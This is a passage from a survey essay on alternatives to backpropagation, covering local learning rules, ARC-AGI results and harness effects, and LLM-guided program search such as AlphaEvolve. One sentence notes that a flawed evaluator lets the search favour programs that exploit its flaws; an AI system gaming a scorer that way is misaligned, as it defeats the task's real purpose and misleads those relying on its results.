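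On ImageNet, accuracy has generally risen with the quality of the feedback. Random feedback weights did very badly on ResNet-18, weights with the correct signs came within five points of backpropagation, and weights that learn to match the forward ones came within about half a point. These results come from different papers, but the differences are much too large for training details to explain. Lin and colleagues also measured how closely each method's error signals matched those of backpropagation. Their own method had the closest match and the highest accuracy of the direct-feedback methods. Target propagation shows a similar pattern. *Towards Scaling Difference Target Propagation by Learning Backprop Targets* (2022) trained the feedback weights so that the updates lined up with backpropagation's, and reported the method's best result on ImageNet images shrunk to 32 × 32 pixels.

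A learning rule can work well without closely matching backpropagation's gradients. Xiao and colleagues stress that sign-symmetry gets the size and sign of many gradients wrong, yet it still outperformed backpropagation on AlexNet. A close match also doesn't make a rule practical. Predictive coding can reproduce backpropagation's gradients almost exactly, but in one demonstration this took about 100 times as much computation, because the network had to settle before every update.

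There is much less evidence on rules that use no output error. Al Mubasher and Awad report that a spiking network trained by spike timing reached 95% on handwritten digits with 6,400 neurons, but simple methods also do well on this task. In Leutenegger's comparison on CIFAR-10, backpropagation scored 75.0%, spike timing 57.4%, predictive coding 56.7% and feedback alignment 38.8%. However, backpropagation trained the last two layers of the spike-timing and predictive-coding networks. A fair test of what those rules contributed would compare these networks with one that has the same trained layers on top of random features. The study's untrained network, which scored 10.0%, had no trained layers.

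Other new rules have had similarly limited tests. *Learning by Steering the Neural Dynamics* (Scardecchia, 2025) presents a rule that neither computes nor approximates a gradient, and tests it on a harder variant of handwritten digits. *Guiding Sparse Neural Networks with Neurobiological Principles to Elicit Biologically Plausible Representations* (2026) reports a rule that stays stable in networks of up to 10 hidden layers, also on digits, and works best when backpropagation trains the output layer. In reinforcement learning, *Diffusing Blame* notes that nobody had shown the older reward-modulated Hebbian rules working with deep networks on standard control tasks.

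Most of the progress at scale has therefore come from finding more biologically plausible ways to get close to the gradient. This is encouraging for the theory that brains approximate backpropagation, but it does not show that a different kind of learning can replace backpropagation. Al Mubasher and Awad say they would change their assessment if a strictly local rule matched backpropagation on full ImageNet, or on a GPT-class language model, with comparable computing power.

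### Do today's chips favour backpropagation?

Sara Hooker's phrase *the hardware lottery* describes research ideas that win partly because they suit the machines available. Al Mubasher and Awad apply it to backpropagation, whose forward and backward passes both consist mostly of the dense, batched multiplications that graphics chips do best. The chips' fast memory can also store all the activity that the backward pass needs. Brain-inspired rules often suit these chips poorly because they need occasional spikes, a separate memory at each connection and an update after every example. Rules that wait for a network to settle must repeat the same calculation many times.

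Hardware has limited some experiments. Bartunov and colleagues could not run direct feedback alignment on ImageNet because its feedback connections, which link the output to every unit in the network, did not fit in a graphics card's 16 gigabytes of memory. Other hardware may suit the method much better. Lin and colleagues cite work that uses scattered light to do the method's random multiplication, with higher throughput and less energy than backpropagation on conventional chips.

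But the hardware lottery can't explain the worst results. Feedback alignment and sign-symmetry perform nearly identical calculations on a graphics chip, and Xiao and colleagues trained both for 50 passes through the data. On ResNet-18, feedback alignment reached 9.5% and sign-symmetry 62.1%, so the difference must come from the feedback signal. Backpropagation more plausibly benefits from its long head start in research. Bartunov and colleagues point out that engineers have spent years choosing architectures, starting weights and optimisers that suit backpropagation, and Xiao and colleagues used settings tuned for it in their object-detection tests.

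*Neuromorphic* chips, which keep memory next to the processing units and communicate in spikes, remove much of the hardware disadvantage. Intel's Loihi chip did more than 1,000 times better than conventional solvers on a combined measure of energy and time, but this was on one sparse-coding problem that did not involve training a deep network. Loihi can learn on the chip only with local rules, so engineers usually train large spiking networks on graphics cards with a smoothed form of backpropagation, then move them to neuromorphic hardware. QKFormer, a spiking transformer with 65 million weights, reached 85.7% accuracy on ImageNet after training with smoothed backpropagation.

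## Open competitions: program search and neural networks on ARC-AGI

In many of the experiments described so far, the method's own designers chose the benchmark or, as with Gameworld, built it. ARC-AGI, by contrast, is an open competition with hidden test puzzles. François Chollet designed it in 2019 to be hard for the kind of learning that gradient-trained networks did best.

### Intelligence as efficiency

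AI researchers usually measured progress by a system's skill at a fixed task, such as the board game Go. Chollet objected that developers can produce skill by supplying enough training data or built-in knowledge. According to the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), Chollet's 2019 paper *On the Measure of Intelligence* instead defined intelligence as efficiency in acquiring skills. Suppose two programs that start with no knowledge of a card game end up playing it equally well, one after 20 hands and the other after 20 million. By Chollet's definition, the first is far more intelligent. Case and Danger point out in *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* that the definition has to include efficiency, because blind search with unlimited resources could solve any task.

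Each ARC puzzle shows two to six pairs of coloured grids. The solver must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. Every puzzle has a different rule, so memorised answers don't help, and a handful of examples is too few for ordinary deep learning. The rules rely only on ideas such as objects, counting and simple geometry, which children usually grasp before the age of four, according to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026).

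These conditions suit program search, and the 2019 paper itself sketched a solver that would search for programs in a domain-specific language (DSL).

### A puzzle that a four-block program solves

Real ARC grids have up to 30 × 30 cells, but a 2 × 2 grid is enough to show the method. In this puzzle each digit stands for a colour, and a slash starts a new row.

| | Input | Output |
| --- | --- | --- |
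| Example 1 | 1 0 / 2 3 | 1 0 0 1 / 2 3 3 2 |
| Example 2 | 4 4 / 0 5 | 4 4 4 4 / 0 5 5 0 |
| Test | 0 6 / 7 0 | ? |

Suppose the DSL has five blocks: the input grid x; *mirror*, which swaps left and right; *flip*, which swaps top and bottom; *beside*, which joins two grids side by side; and *above*, which stacks them. The search tries the shortest programs first. The programs x, mirror(x) and flip(x) fail because the output must be wider than the input. The program beside(x, x) gives a grid of the right size, but its first row for Example 1 is 1 0 1 0 instead of 1 0 0 1. Of the 29 programs with up to four blocks, only beside(x, mirror(x)) reproduces both examples. On the test grid it gives 0 6 6 0 / 7 0 0 7.

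With up to eight blocks there are already 5,709 programs, so puzzles that combine several rules are much harder for this kind of search.

### Three versions and their hidden sets

People take about 30 seconds to solve a puzzle in ARC-AGI-1, the 2019 version. ARC-AGI-2, released in March 2025, kept the format but requires several steps of reasoning, and people need about 300 seconds per puzzle. According to ARC Prize, the designers also removed every puzzle that entrants had solved in the first contest, because those were open to brute-force search.

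ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaced the puzzles with simple turn-based games. The player sees a 64 × 64 grid and has a few keys and sometimes a pointer, but gets no instructions or stated goal. The score compares the number of actions a system takes on each level with the number people took when they first saw the game, and 100% means matching or beating people on every level. Thinking and running code do not count as actions, so the scoring favours a player that works out the rules and plans with them before moving.

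Scores on different sets of puzzles are not directly comparable. The *ARC-AGI-2 Technical Report* (2026) describes three evaluation sets of 120 puzzles each:

- Anyone can see the Public set, so developers can tune a system to it, even without meaning to.
- The Semi-Private set is hidden, but companies may have seen its puzzles when their models were tested over the internet. ARC Prize uses it for its main leaderboard and for live scores during contests.
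- The Private set has never left the organisers' control, and it decides the contests.

ARC-AGI-3 has the same three kinds of set, and its 25 public games are deliberately easier than the hidden ones.

### From brute force to reasoning models

The first contest ran on the data-science site Kaggle in 2020, offered $20,000 and drew 913 teams. The winner solved about 20% of the private puzzles by brute-force search over a library of hand-written blocks. Program search remained the dominant approach for the next three years. Language models were far behind. Willison (2024) quotes Chollet's figures of 0% for GPT-3 in 2020 and 5% for GPT-4o in 2024.

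The 2024 contest had over $1 million in prizes, and the best score rose from 33% to 55.5%, according to ARC Prize (2024). The winning entry, which had to be open source, solved 53.5% of the private puzzles. The gains came from *test-time training*, in which a network already trained on many puzzles trains further on the examples in each new one. If a puzzle has three examples, the network can train to predict the output of each from its input and the other two examples. Rotating the grids and swapping the colours turns these three exercises into hundreds. The method still uses gradient descent, but it adapts the weights to each puzzle separately.

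Kevin Ellis, the lead designer of DreamCoder, co-wrote that year's best paper. It compared networks that write a program to fit the examples (*induction*) with networks that predict the output grid directly (*transduction*), and found the two approaches highly complementary. A team from MIT and Cornell used test-time training to solve 47.5% of the Semi-Private set, according to ARC Prize (2024).

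OpenAI's o3 overtook all of these in December 2024. It was a *reasoning model*, a language model that works through a problem at length before answering. It solved 75.7% of the Semi-Private set within a $10,000 limit on computing costs, and 87.5% with 172 times as much computation. OpenAI had trained it on the public ARC puzzles, but Chollet called the result a surprising and important jump in the ability to adapt to new tasks.

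Deep learning also needed less outside data than Chollet assumed when he designed the benchmark. Vakde, in *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, solved 44% of the public ARC-AGI-1 puzzles without program search, using a small transformer trained from scratch in an hour and a half on one consumer graphics card. Hu, Cy and colleagues (2026), in *ARC Is a Vision Problem*, also did without program search. They treated the puzzles as images and reached 60.4% on ARC-AGI-1 with a network trained only on ARC data.

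### ARC-AGI-2 and a solver with no neural network

The 2025 contest drew 1,455 teams. NVARC, a team from NVIDIA, won with 24.03% on the private ARC-AGI-2 set at $0.20 per puzzle. It used a language model with 4 billion weights, artificially generated puzzles and test-time training. ARC Prize (2025) reported 37.6% for Claude Opus 4.5, a commercial reasoning model, at $2.20 per puzzle.

Writing programs worked badly for Trelis, a team with much less computing power than the large companies. *Solving ARC Prize Tasks by Writing Python Code* describes the three months the team spent extending SOAR, a system that fine-tunes a language model to write and improve its own solutions. SOAR had won second prize in the 2025 paper awards, but the extended version solved only two of the 120 puzzles (1.67%) in the Semi-Private ARC-AGI-2 set.

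AlexNot, which Case and Danger built in 2026, uses no neural network. It evolves programs and prefers those that compress the examples best, a criterion similar to minimum description length. Hand-written pattern-matchers for ideas such as objects and symmetry guide the search. AlexNot solved 16 puzzles (13.33%) in the public ARC-AGI-2 set, using about 30 seconds of CPU time per puzzle. This cost about $0.000035 per puzzle, over 5,000 times less than NVARC.

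| System | Neural network | ARC-AGI-2 set | Score | Cost per puzzle |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AlexNot (2026) | No | Public | 13.33% | $0.000035 |
| NVARC (2025) | Yes | Private | 24.03% | $0.20 |
| AlexNot with NVARC (2026) | Yes | Contest leaderboard | 31.53% | – |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (2025) | Yes | Semi-Private | 37.6% | $2.20 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash (July 2026) | Yes | Semi-Private | 61.4% | $0.04 |
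| Yi-Chia Chen's entry (December 2026) | Yes | Private | 91.25% | – |

Case and Danger say their 13.33% is on par with the top three private scores of 2025, but their score is on a public set and the others are on a hidden one. They also take the combined score of 31.53% as evidence that neural and symbolic methods work better together. This is plausible, since the two systems solve puzzles in very different ways, but the 7.5-point gain over NVARC's winning score is also partly due to using a different set of puzzles. AlexNot's most impressive result is its low cost.

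Reasoning models soon became cheap too. The DeepSeek figures come from ARC Prize's *DeepSeek V4 Flash 0731*, which also reports that the model scored 89.0% on ARC-AGI-1 at $0.02 per puzzle. On ARC-AGI-2, the model scored more than twice as high as NVARC at a fifth of the cost, though on a different hidden set.

The 2026 contest effectively finished ARC-AGI-2. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that four teams passed the 85% target on the private set, and that a network of 76 million weights trained from scratch scored 35.69% on the public leaderboard. Faisal attributes the year's progress to the combination of symbolic reasoning and test-time adaptation, but does not separate their contributions.

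High scores on the first two versions are weaker evidence of quick learning than they appear. A company can have a model invent millions of ARC-like puzzles, solve them, check the answers and train on the successful reasoning, until few rules are new to it. *ARC-AGI-3* argues that this has happened, whether by accident or on purpose. When the foundation tested Gemini 3, the prompt contained only grids of numbers, but the model's reasoning called 3 green and 6 magenta, as in the standard ARC colour code. A model trained this way has gained much of its skill from practice on similar puzzles, which Chollet wanted to exclude.

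### ARC-AGI-3 and the software around the model

At the launch of ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026, the best verified score on the Semi-Private games was 0.51%. By July, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had raised it to 7.78%, according to Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026) in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*.

These scores depend heavily on the *harness*, the software that passes the game to the model and controls what the model can keep between moves. ARC Prize's standard harness is the same for every model and provides no tools, and the model keeps only the notes it writes. OpenAI's *How two settings tripled our ARC-AGI-3 scores* attributes much of Sol's weak performance to this setup, which discarded the model's earlier reasoning.

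GPT-6 Astra's two September scores on the Semi-Private games show how much the harness matters. Astra scored 62.7% with the standard harness, at a total cost of $26,098, and 99.9% with a harness that preserved its reasoning between requests, at a total cost of $18,817, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. It used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels. The preserving harness also helped when reasoning effort was set to none and Astra did hardly any reasoning before each move. It still scored 96.7%, according to TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*. The article adds that the widely repeated comparison of Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8% mixes the two harnesses.

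Faisal reports the same pattern for later models.

| Model | Standard harness | Harness that preserves reasoning |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | – |

Entrants in the ARC-AGI-3 contest have to use models that run offline. Tufa Labs won with a score of 72.56%. An earlier version of its entry used a 27-billion-parameter model that played by writing and running Python. According to ARC Prize, Tufa Labs found that the model played worse with hand-made tools than when it was left to improvise.

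### Systems that write down the rules

ARC Prize's analysis found that Astra turned unfamiliar games into compact *symbolic world models*. It wrote the mechanics as logical rules and invented its own shorthand, in effect a small DSL for each game, to track the state and plan moves. In one game it noted the level, the direction a hub faced, the lengths of the moving parts and what each control did.

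Schema, the harness that Zeng and colleagues built, makes this way of working compulsory. It has three main steps:

1. The language model decides what the grid contains: which cells form objects, and which of their properties matter.
2. It writes a program that predicts how those objects change after each action. Schema tests the program against the moves already played, and the model revises it where the predictions are wrong.
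3. It plans inside the program, then plays the plan and watches for surprises.

Suppose a blue square moves one cell to the right each time the player presses a key. The first program might add 1 to the square's column. If the square later stops at a grey cell, the program's prediction is wrong, and the model adds a rule that grey cells block movement. The model can then try hundreds of routes in the program without taking any actions in the game.

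Schema leaves the weights of the language model unchanged. With GPT-5.6 Sol it scored 95.35% on the 25 public games, where Sol had scored 13.33% without it. With two Claude models it reached about 99%. Zeng and colleagues measured these scores themselves on the easier public set, so they aren't comparable with the verified Semi-Private scores. When a game scored below 80, the team also replayed it with a stronger model or setting and kept the better result, which slightly inflates the scores.

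Schema's results don't show which part of the harness helped. Rodionov (2026), in *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification to Solve ARC-AGI-3?*, tested this on the public games with four versions of one coding agent. The first kept its theory of the game as text. The second also had to maintain a runnable program, the third had to simplify that program regularly, and the fourth had to check it exactly against every recorded frame.

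With GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, the version with all the requirements always came first, sometimes narrowly, but used far more computation. Requiring only a program was less useful, and with GPT-5.5 the agent that kept its theory as text did better than the one that had to maintain a program. Switching to a stronger model or letting it think longer often mattered more than any of the requirements. With GPT-5.6 Sol at maximum effort, the text version completed every public level with 41% fewer actions than people took. The version that checked its program scored higher still and also completed every level at a lower effort setting.

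Each agent played each game once, so small differences mean little. All four could also run Python at any time, so Rodionov tested whether requiring an agent to keep a program helps, not whether an agent could manage without code.

### Did gradient learning acquire program induction, or need it?

This record can be read as showing that gradient learning acquired program induction by itself. The most accurate systems in every recent contest contain a network trained by gradient descent. In the standard harness, Astra has no interpreter, so it must use its own weights both to write rules and to work out their consequences. In Rodionov's results, the imposed machinery became less necessary as the models improved, and Tufa Labs' experience with hand-made tools also supports this reading. On this reading, the alternatives identified an ability that networks lacked, and more training supplied it.

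The other reading is that program induction was needed. Making language models larger barely raised the ARC-AGI-1 score for four years, and *ARC-AGI-3* reports that even the latest models do poorly on ARC-AGI-1 without reasoning at test time. Scores rose when systems began to form explicit hypotheses and test them. Schema also supports this reading, since it greatly improved a model without changing its weights. Gary Marcus, a psychologist who has long criticised pure deep learning, took Astra's notes as vindication. His *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (Marcus, 2026) treats them as evidence for symbolic world models, but adds that nobody outside OpenAI knows how robust the ability is.

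The two readings are partly about different stages of learning. Astra's weights don't change during a game, so it learns the game's rules by revising what it has written, without following a gradient. It gained this ability through gradient descent on a very large amount of data. Both readings can therefore be right, and neither supports replacing gradient learning. Marcus wants neural and symbolic methods combined, and Case and Danger say the field should not return to purely symbolic AI.

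The second reading is weaker for the grid puzzles than for the games. Hu and colleagues' network solved most of ARC-AGI-1 by predicting grids directly, so explicit programs are not the only way to solve such puzzles. In the games, a player must plan many moves ahead under rules it has just discovered, which makes an explicit model much more useful. But Astra's notes don't show how it chose its moves. Researchers could test whether the notes guide its moves by changing one rule in them, such as which key rotates the hub, and checking whether Astra's next moves follow the altered rule.

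## Working systems: program search guided by language models

In the ARC-AGI games, a language model writes and tests programs to work out existing rules. FunSearch and AlphaEvolve, both built at Google DeepMind, also combine a language model with program testing, but they search for programs that nobody has written before. Both are hybrid systems because a gradient-trained network proposes every candidate program.

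### The loop

*Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models* (2023) introduced FunSearch, which pairs a pretrained language model with an automatic evaluator. According to Google DeepMind (2023), it made the first discoveries on open mathematical problems with a language model. AlphaEvolve, which Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025) presented in *AlphaEvolve*, extends the same loop. Suppose the task is to fit 26 circles into a square without overlaps so that their radii add up to as much as possible:

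1. A person writes a simple starting program that places the circles, and an evaluator that checks for overlaps and returns the sum of the radii.
2. The system picks a parent program from its database, along with a few others as inspiration.
3. It puts these programs and their scores into a prompt and asks a language model for an improvement.
4. The model replies with edits, each naming a block of code to find and the block to put in its place.
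5. The evaluator runs the edited program, on easy tests first so that broken programs fail quickly.
6. The program and its scores go into the database, and the loop returns to step 2.

The database favours high-scoring programs but also maintains variety. It draws on two older ideas from evolutionary computing: keeping the best program of each kind, and evolving several separate populations side by side.

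Genetic programming has for decades searched for programs by repeatedly changing candidates and keeping the best, but with mutation rules that people wrote by hand. A language model trained on enough code can suggest sensible changes without such rules. FunSearch evolved a single Python function of up to 20 lines, needed millions of samples, and gained nothing from a larger model. AlphaEvolve edits whole files with only thousands of samples, and better models improve its results. Both systems work only on problems where a computer can score the result, and if the scoring is flawed, the search favors programs that exploit the flaws.

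### From 49 multiplications to 48

The usual way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices takes 64 multiplications of single numbers. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a method for 2 × 2 matrices that takes 7 instead of 8. Treating a 4 × 4 matrix as a 2 × 2 arrangement of blocks and applying the method twice takes 7 × 7 = 49. (Additions don't count, because the entries can themselves be huge blocks, which take far longer to multiply than to add.)

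In every method of this kind, each product is a weighted sum of the first matrix's 16 entries times a weighted sum of the second's, and each entry of the answer is a weighted sum of the products. A method with 48 multiplications is therefore a list of 48 × (16 + 16 + 16) = 2,304 weights, which must satisfy 4,096 equations to give the right answer for every pair of matrices.

Novikov and colleagues had AlphaEvolve evolve a standard gradient-descent program that searches for the weights, rather than produce the weights directly. The starting version chose random weights, measured how far they were from satisfying the equations, and adjusted them with the Adam optimiser. The evaluator ran each new version on several matrix sizes from several random starts and rounded the weights to whole or half numbers so that it could check them exactly. It scored each program by the fewest multiplications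 it reached and the share of starts that reached that number. The second score gave programs credit for progress before they broke any record.

One published set of changes took 15 mutations. Among other things, the evolved program:

- starts with smaller weights, to favour methods with few multiplications;
- adds noise that fades as the run goes on;
- limits large weights with a threshold that rises and falls in cycles;
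- penalises weights that are far from whole or half numbers, gently at first and then more strongly.

AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers using 48 scalar multiplications, the first improvement on Strassen's algorithm in this setting in 56 years. It also set records for 13 other matrix sizes.

Davis (2025), in *Some comments on AlphaEvolve*, doubted that the 4 × 4 result was useful. Multiplying two complex numbers takes three real multiplications, so the new method's 48 complex multiplications could require as many as 144 real ones, even for matrices of real numbers. Two weeks later Dumas, Pernet and Sedoglavic (2025) published *A non-commutative algorithm for multiplying 4x4 matrices using 48 non-complex multiplications*, which removed that objection. Epoch AI's *The Rank of the 4×4 Matrix-Multiplication Tensor* lists 48 multiplications as the record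 and finding a method with 47 as an open problem.

### Results in use

AlphaEvolve's scheduling rule for Google's data centres is short enough to check by hand. For each machine that could take a job, it calculates the shares of the free processors and free memory that the job would use. It adds the two shares and their two ratios (each share divided by the other), and the job goes to the machine with the lowest total, subject to the scheduler's other objectives. Suppose a job needs 2 processors and 4 gigabytes of memory. On a machine with 4 processors and 8 gigabytes free, both shares are 0.5 and the total is 0.5 + 0.5 + 1 + 1 = 3. On one with 4 processors and 40 gigabytes free, the shares are 0.5 and 0.1 and the total is 0.5 + 0.1 + 0.2 + 5 = 5.8. The rule picks the first machine, which avoids leaving the second with plenty of memory but too few processors to use it.

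Novikov and colleagues report that this rule recovers 0.7% of Google's computing capacity on average. They chose it over a deep reinforcement-learning system because it performed better and engineers could read it, debug it and predict its behavior. Although a neural network proposed the rule, this is some of the best evidence that a program can be a better end product than a network.

AlphaEvolve removed unnecessary bits from an arithmetic circuit in Google's AI chips, though tools used later in the design process caught the same saving independently. It also found a better way to split up large matrix multiplications in training code, which made one important operation 23% faster and cut training time for Google's Gemini models by 1%. It sped up a widely used implementation of attention by 32%.

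A year later, Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) described the system as a regular tool for designing the next generation of those chips. The system had also cut the extra data that Google's Spanner database writes by 20%, and in two days it had found better rules for managing a cache, a job that had previously taken people months. Outside Google, FM Logistic used it to improve routing by 10.4%, and Klarna used it to double the training speed of one of its largest transformers. Google Cloud made AlphaEvolve generally available in July 2026, according to an update to *AlphaEvolve on Google Cloud* (Vuskovic and Nawalgaria, 2025). Several of these results make gradient-trained networks faster or more accurate, so program search is helping gradient-based learning as well as offering an alternative to it.

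Novikov and colleagues tested AlphaEvolve on over 50 open problems in mathematics. It matched the best known answer for about 75% of them and found a better one for about 20%. One of these problems was the *kissing number*, the largest number of non-overlapping spheres that can touch a central sphere of the same size. In 11 dimensions, AlphaEvolve raised the best known lower bound from 592 to 593. The proven upper bound is 868.

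Davis complained that Novikov and colleagues had not disclosed how much human time and how many failed attempts these results took. Later work suggests that the human time is large. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) reports that experts spent many months refining their goals and discovering hidden constraints before AlphaEvolve produced valid solutions.

### How much does the evolution add?

Novikov and colleagues tested AlphaEvolve on two tasks, matrix multiplication and kissing numbers, removing one part of the system at a time. Results were clearly worse when the system kept giving the model the same starting program instead of evolved ones. They were also worse without background information in the prompt and, on matrix multiplication, when the system used only a small language model.

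*Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (Gideoni, Risi and Gal, 2026) compares evolution with two simpler searches on nine of AlphaEvolve's problems. *Plain sampling* asks the model for many independent programs and keeps the best. *Sequential sampling* also shows the model some earlier programs, chosen at random from those that ran. With a budget of $20 per problem, plain sampling matched or beat ShinkaEvolve, an open-source relative of AlphaEvolve, on four problems, and sequential sampling on six.

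*Hill Sampling for Test-Time Scaling* (Beck, Ogren and Kobren, 2026) uses a much simplified form of evolutionary search. The method prompts the model with the best program so far, requests 64 or 512 edits, keeps the best result if it is at least as good as the current program, and repeats.

| Problem | AlphaEvolve | ShinkaEvolve | Plain sampling | Sequential sampling | Hill Sampling |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
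| Circle packing (higher is better) | 2.63586 | 2.63598 | 2.632 | 2.63590 | 2.63598 |
| Erdős minimum overlap (lower is better) | 0.38092 | 0.3810 | 0.3811 | 0.3812 | 0.38090 |
| Sums and differences of sets (higher is better) | 1.1584 | 1.1095 | 1.1237 | 1.1178 | 1.1095 |
| Kissing number, 11 dimensions (higher is better) | 593 | 402 | 438 | 438 | – |

The columns reflect different models and budgets. AlphaEvolve's budget is unknown and probably much larger, while Hill Sampling used open models of 20 to 32 billion weights. On the first two problems, the differences are so small that the method hardly matters. AlphaEvolve's large lead on the kissing number doesn't show that evolution helps there, since ShinkaEvolve also evolves programs and did worst on that problem.

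Gideoni and colleagues found that how people set up a problem matters more than which search method they use. On one problem from Fourier analysis, every method improved the old record from 0.3523 to 0.3521. When they reformulated the problem to cover a larger class of functions, every method reached 0.3482.

*ShinkaEvolve* (2025), by contrast, found that choosing parents in proportion to their scores worked better than always building on the best program, a method that improved quickly and then stalled. Both findings may be right, since careful selection could matter more when a search makes few attempts. ShinkaEvolve's circle-packing run took about 150 generations, while Hill Sampling's record took 14 rounds of 512 programs, or 7,168 in all.

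Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026), in *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?*, analysed 121 runs of four such systems. About 30% of the lines of code that the models added were identical to lines deleted earlier in the same line of descent. The researchers also took programs from the middle of runs on mathematical problems and tuned only their numerical settings, using 24 evaluations for each program. In 13 of 15 cases, the tuned program did at least as well as the best program from the full run. Much of the apparent invention late in a run is therefore numerical tuning, which an ordinary optimiser can do.

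A language model is not always the best source of candidates either. *Evolutionary Discovery of Bivariate Bicycle Codes with LLM-Guided Search* (2026) searched for quantum error-correcting codes. On the total information the codes could store, a plain genetic algorithm scored 1,037 with 14,000 evaluations, the language model's best programs scored 704 after 213,000, and random search scored 299. But a code must also withstand errors, and the language model did better when this was taken into account. Its best code scored 12.0 on a combined quality measure, while another genetic algorithm, run on two layouts where the model had failed, found codes that scored at most 4.0. The comparison is imperfect because the genetic algorithm that won on storage received no feedback on error resistance.

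Evolving the model instead of the program worked worst. Beck and colleagues used evolution strategies to update the weights of models with 20 to 30 billion parameters during the search. The average program improved, but the best one got worse. A search for records needs only the best result, so a model that writes nine programs scoring 1 and one scoring 9 is more useful than a model that writes ten programs scoring 5, even though the first model's average is lower.

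### The strongest successors, and models without an explicit search

Some 2026 systems add more learning to the evolutionary loop. TTT-Discover keeps training its language model during the search and holds the best published result on the Erdős problem in the table, 0.380876. Beck and colleagues came close, at 0.380882, with a model a sixth of the size and without training it during the search. *Improving the matrix multiplication exponent with modern optimization and AlphaEvolve* (2026) used an optimisation algorithm that AlphaEvolve helped design to lower the best known upper bound on how fast the number of operations needed to multiply matrices grows with their size.

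Other systems leave more of the search to the models. Google (2026) describes Teamwork, in which agents running on Gemini 3.7 Flash criticise and revise one another's work for hours or days. The agents solved seven open problems, including Knuth's Cycles Conjecture, and verified their proof of the conjecture, which runs to more than 40 pages, in the proof checker Lean. *Finding faster quantum algorithms with agents and formal verification* (Shirobokov, Jaderberg and Babbush, 2026) used similar teams of agents. Radar Digital's *Google uses AI to optimize quantum algorithms by up to 290 times* (2026) reports that these were Gemini 4 agents and that they also checked their results in Lean. AIAIAI.FYI's *Research* cites the mathematician Gil Kalai as saying that OpenAI released papers in November 2026 that disproved the polynomial Hirsch conjecture and settled the Erdős–Rado sunflower conjecture.

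AlphaEvolve can score a packing of circles, so it can select programs that are only slightly better. These problems require proofs, and half a proof usually has no score, so an evolutionary search has nothing to select on. The reasoning model must judge which ideas are promising, as a mathematician would. Scored searches remain useful for constructions and engineering, where small gains are valuable and easy to measure, but the most famous recent results in mathematics did not need them.

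### Language models that write probabilistic programs

A language model can also write a program for a Bayesian learner to reason with. Earlier probabilistic programs, such as the one for handwritten characters, took an expert a long time to design and covered only one kind of problem. Wong, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Open-World Cognition as On-Demand Synthesis of Probabilistic Models*, built a system that writes a new one for each question. Given a story about a sporting event, the language model:

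1. translates the observations and questions into code;
2. describes the background facts that matter, such as that stronger athletes tend to row faster;
3. lists which quantities depend on which;
4. writes a full probabilistic program in the language WebPPL.

A standard inference algorithm then runs the program to answer the questions. At each stage the system generates several candidates, and the language model scores them to choose the best.

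For example, suppose Ana beats Ben at tug-of-war. Each is equally likely to be strong or weak, a strong player beats a weak one 90% of the time, and equally strong players each win half the time. Bayes' rule then raises the probability that Ana is strong from 50% to 70%. If we also learn that Ben had an injured wrist, a fixed program cannot represent that fact. A newly written program can treat an injured player as weak, which gives a probability of 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.5), or 64%, because beating an injured player is weaker evidence that Ana is strong.

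Wong and colleagues compared the system with people in three experiments. The first used detailed stories about tug-of-war, canoe racing and biathlon. The second left out how the quantities were related, and the third added new considerations that other participants had made up. In all three, the system's answers were closer to people's than those of the same language model working alone, whether it answered directly or reasoned step by step first. This supports using the network to select what is relevant and the program to keep the conclusions consistent. However, the experiments measured similarity to people's judgements, which can be wrong. The interactive system tested on CodeARC is better evidence that explicit Bayesian inference improves accuracy.

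*Synthesizing symbolic models of human and machine reasoning at scale* (2026) used a language model to explain people's mistakes on ARC puzzles. It gave the model the correct program for a puzzle and a person's wrong answer, and asked for edits that would make the program produce that answer. After filtering, this gave 8,246 distinct programs, each a possible account of what somebody had misunderstood. The method selects programs by whether they reproduce the answer and does not compute probabilities, but a Bayesian model could use such programs as its hypotheses.

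### Vindicated or absorbed?

Supporters of program synthesis can point out that the discoveries in FunSearch and AlphaEvolve happen outside the network. The language model's weights stay fixed while a collection of tested programs grows. The model's suggestions are often wrong, but the programs that are kept can be trusted because an evaluator checks them. The results, such as the scheduling rule, are also the kind of short, exact, readable code that program synthesis researchers always promised. Fijalkow (2026), in *Is Program Synthesis Soluble in Large Language Models?*, argues on similar grounds that the field's formal methods matter more than ever, because language models are fluent but offer no guarantee of correctness.

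The opposing case is that deep learning has absorbed program synthesis. Researchers spent decades developing small languages, enumeration methods and mutation rules to contain the exponential growth in the number of programs. Language models trained on human code have replaced nearly all of these techniques. Better models have since made the surrounding search simpler. FunSearch used millions of samples, AlphaEvolve used thousands, and Hill Sampling keeps only the best program so far. AlphaEvolve's most famous result also came from evolving a program that uses gradient descent.

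The absorption case is stronger on where the ability to write good programs comes from, although the genetic algorithm for quantum codes shows that a search without a network can still win on a narrow problem with a well-chosen representation. The vindication case is stronger on checking, because every successful system here, including the simplest, runs its candidates or verifies them in a proof checker. That is a reason to build hybrids, but it gives little support to replacing gradient learning. A better test of replacement would swap the language model for a proposer that had never used gradients and keep the evaluator, problems and computing budget the same.

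## Company records: firms that bet on other methods

Since 2005 a few firms have tried to build businesses on machines that learn without relying on backpropagation. Their founders mostly promised AI that would need less data or keep learning while in use. Some firms failed and others were sold, and several of their researchers later worked on neural networks trained by gradient descent.

### Numenta and Vicarious

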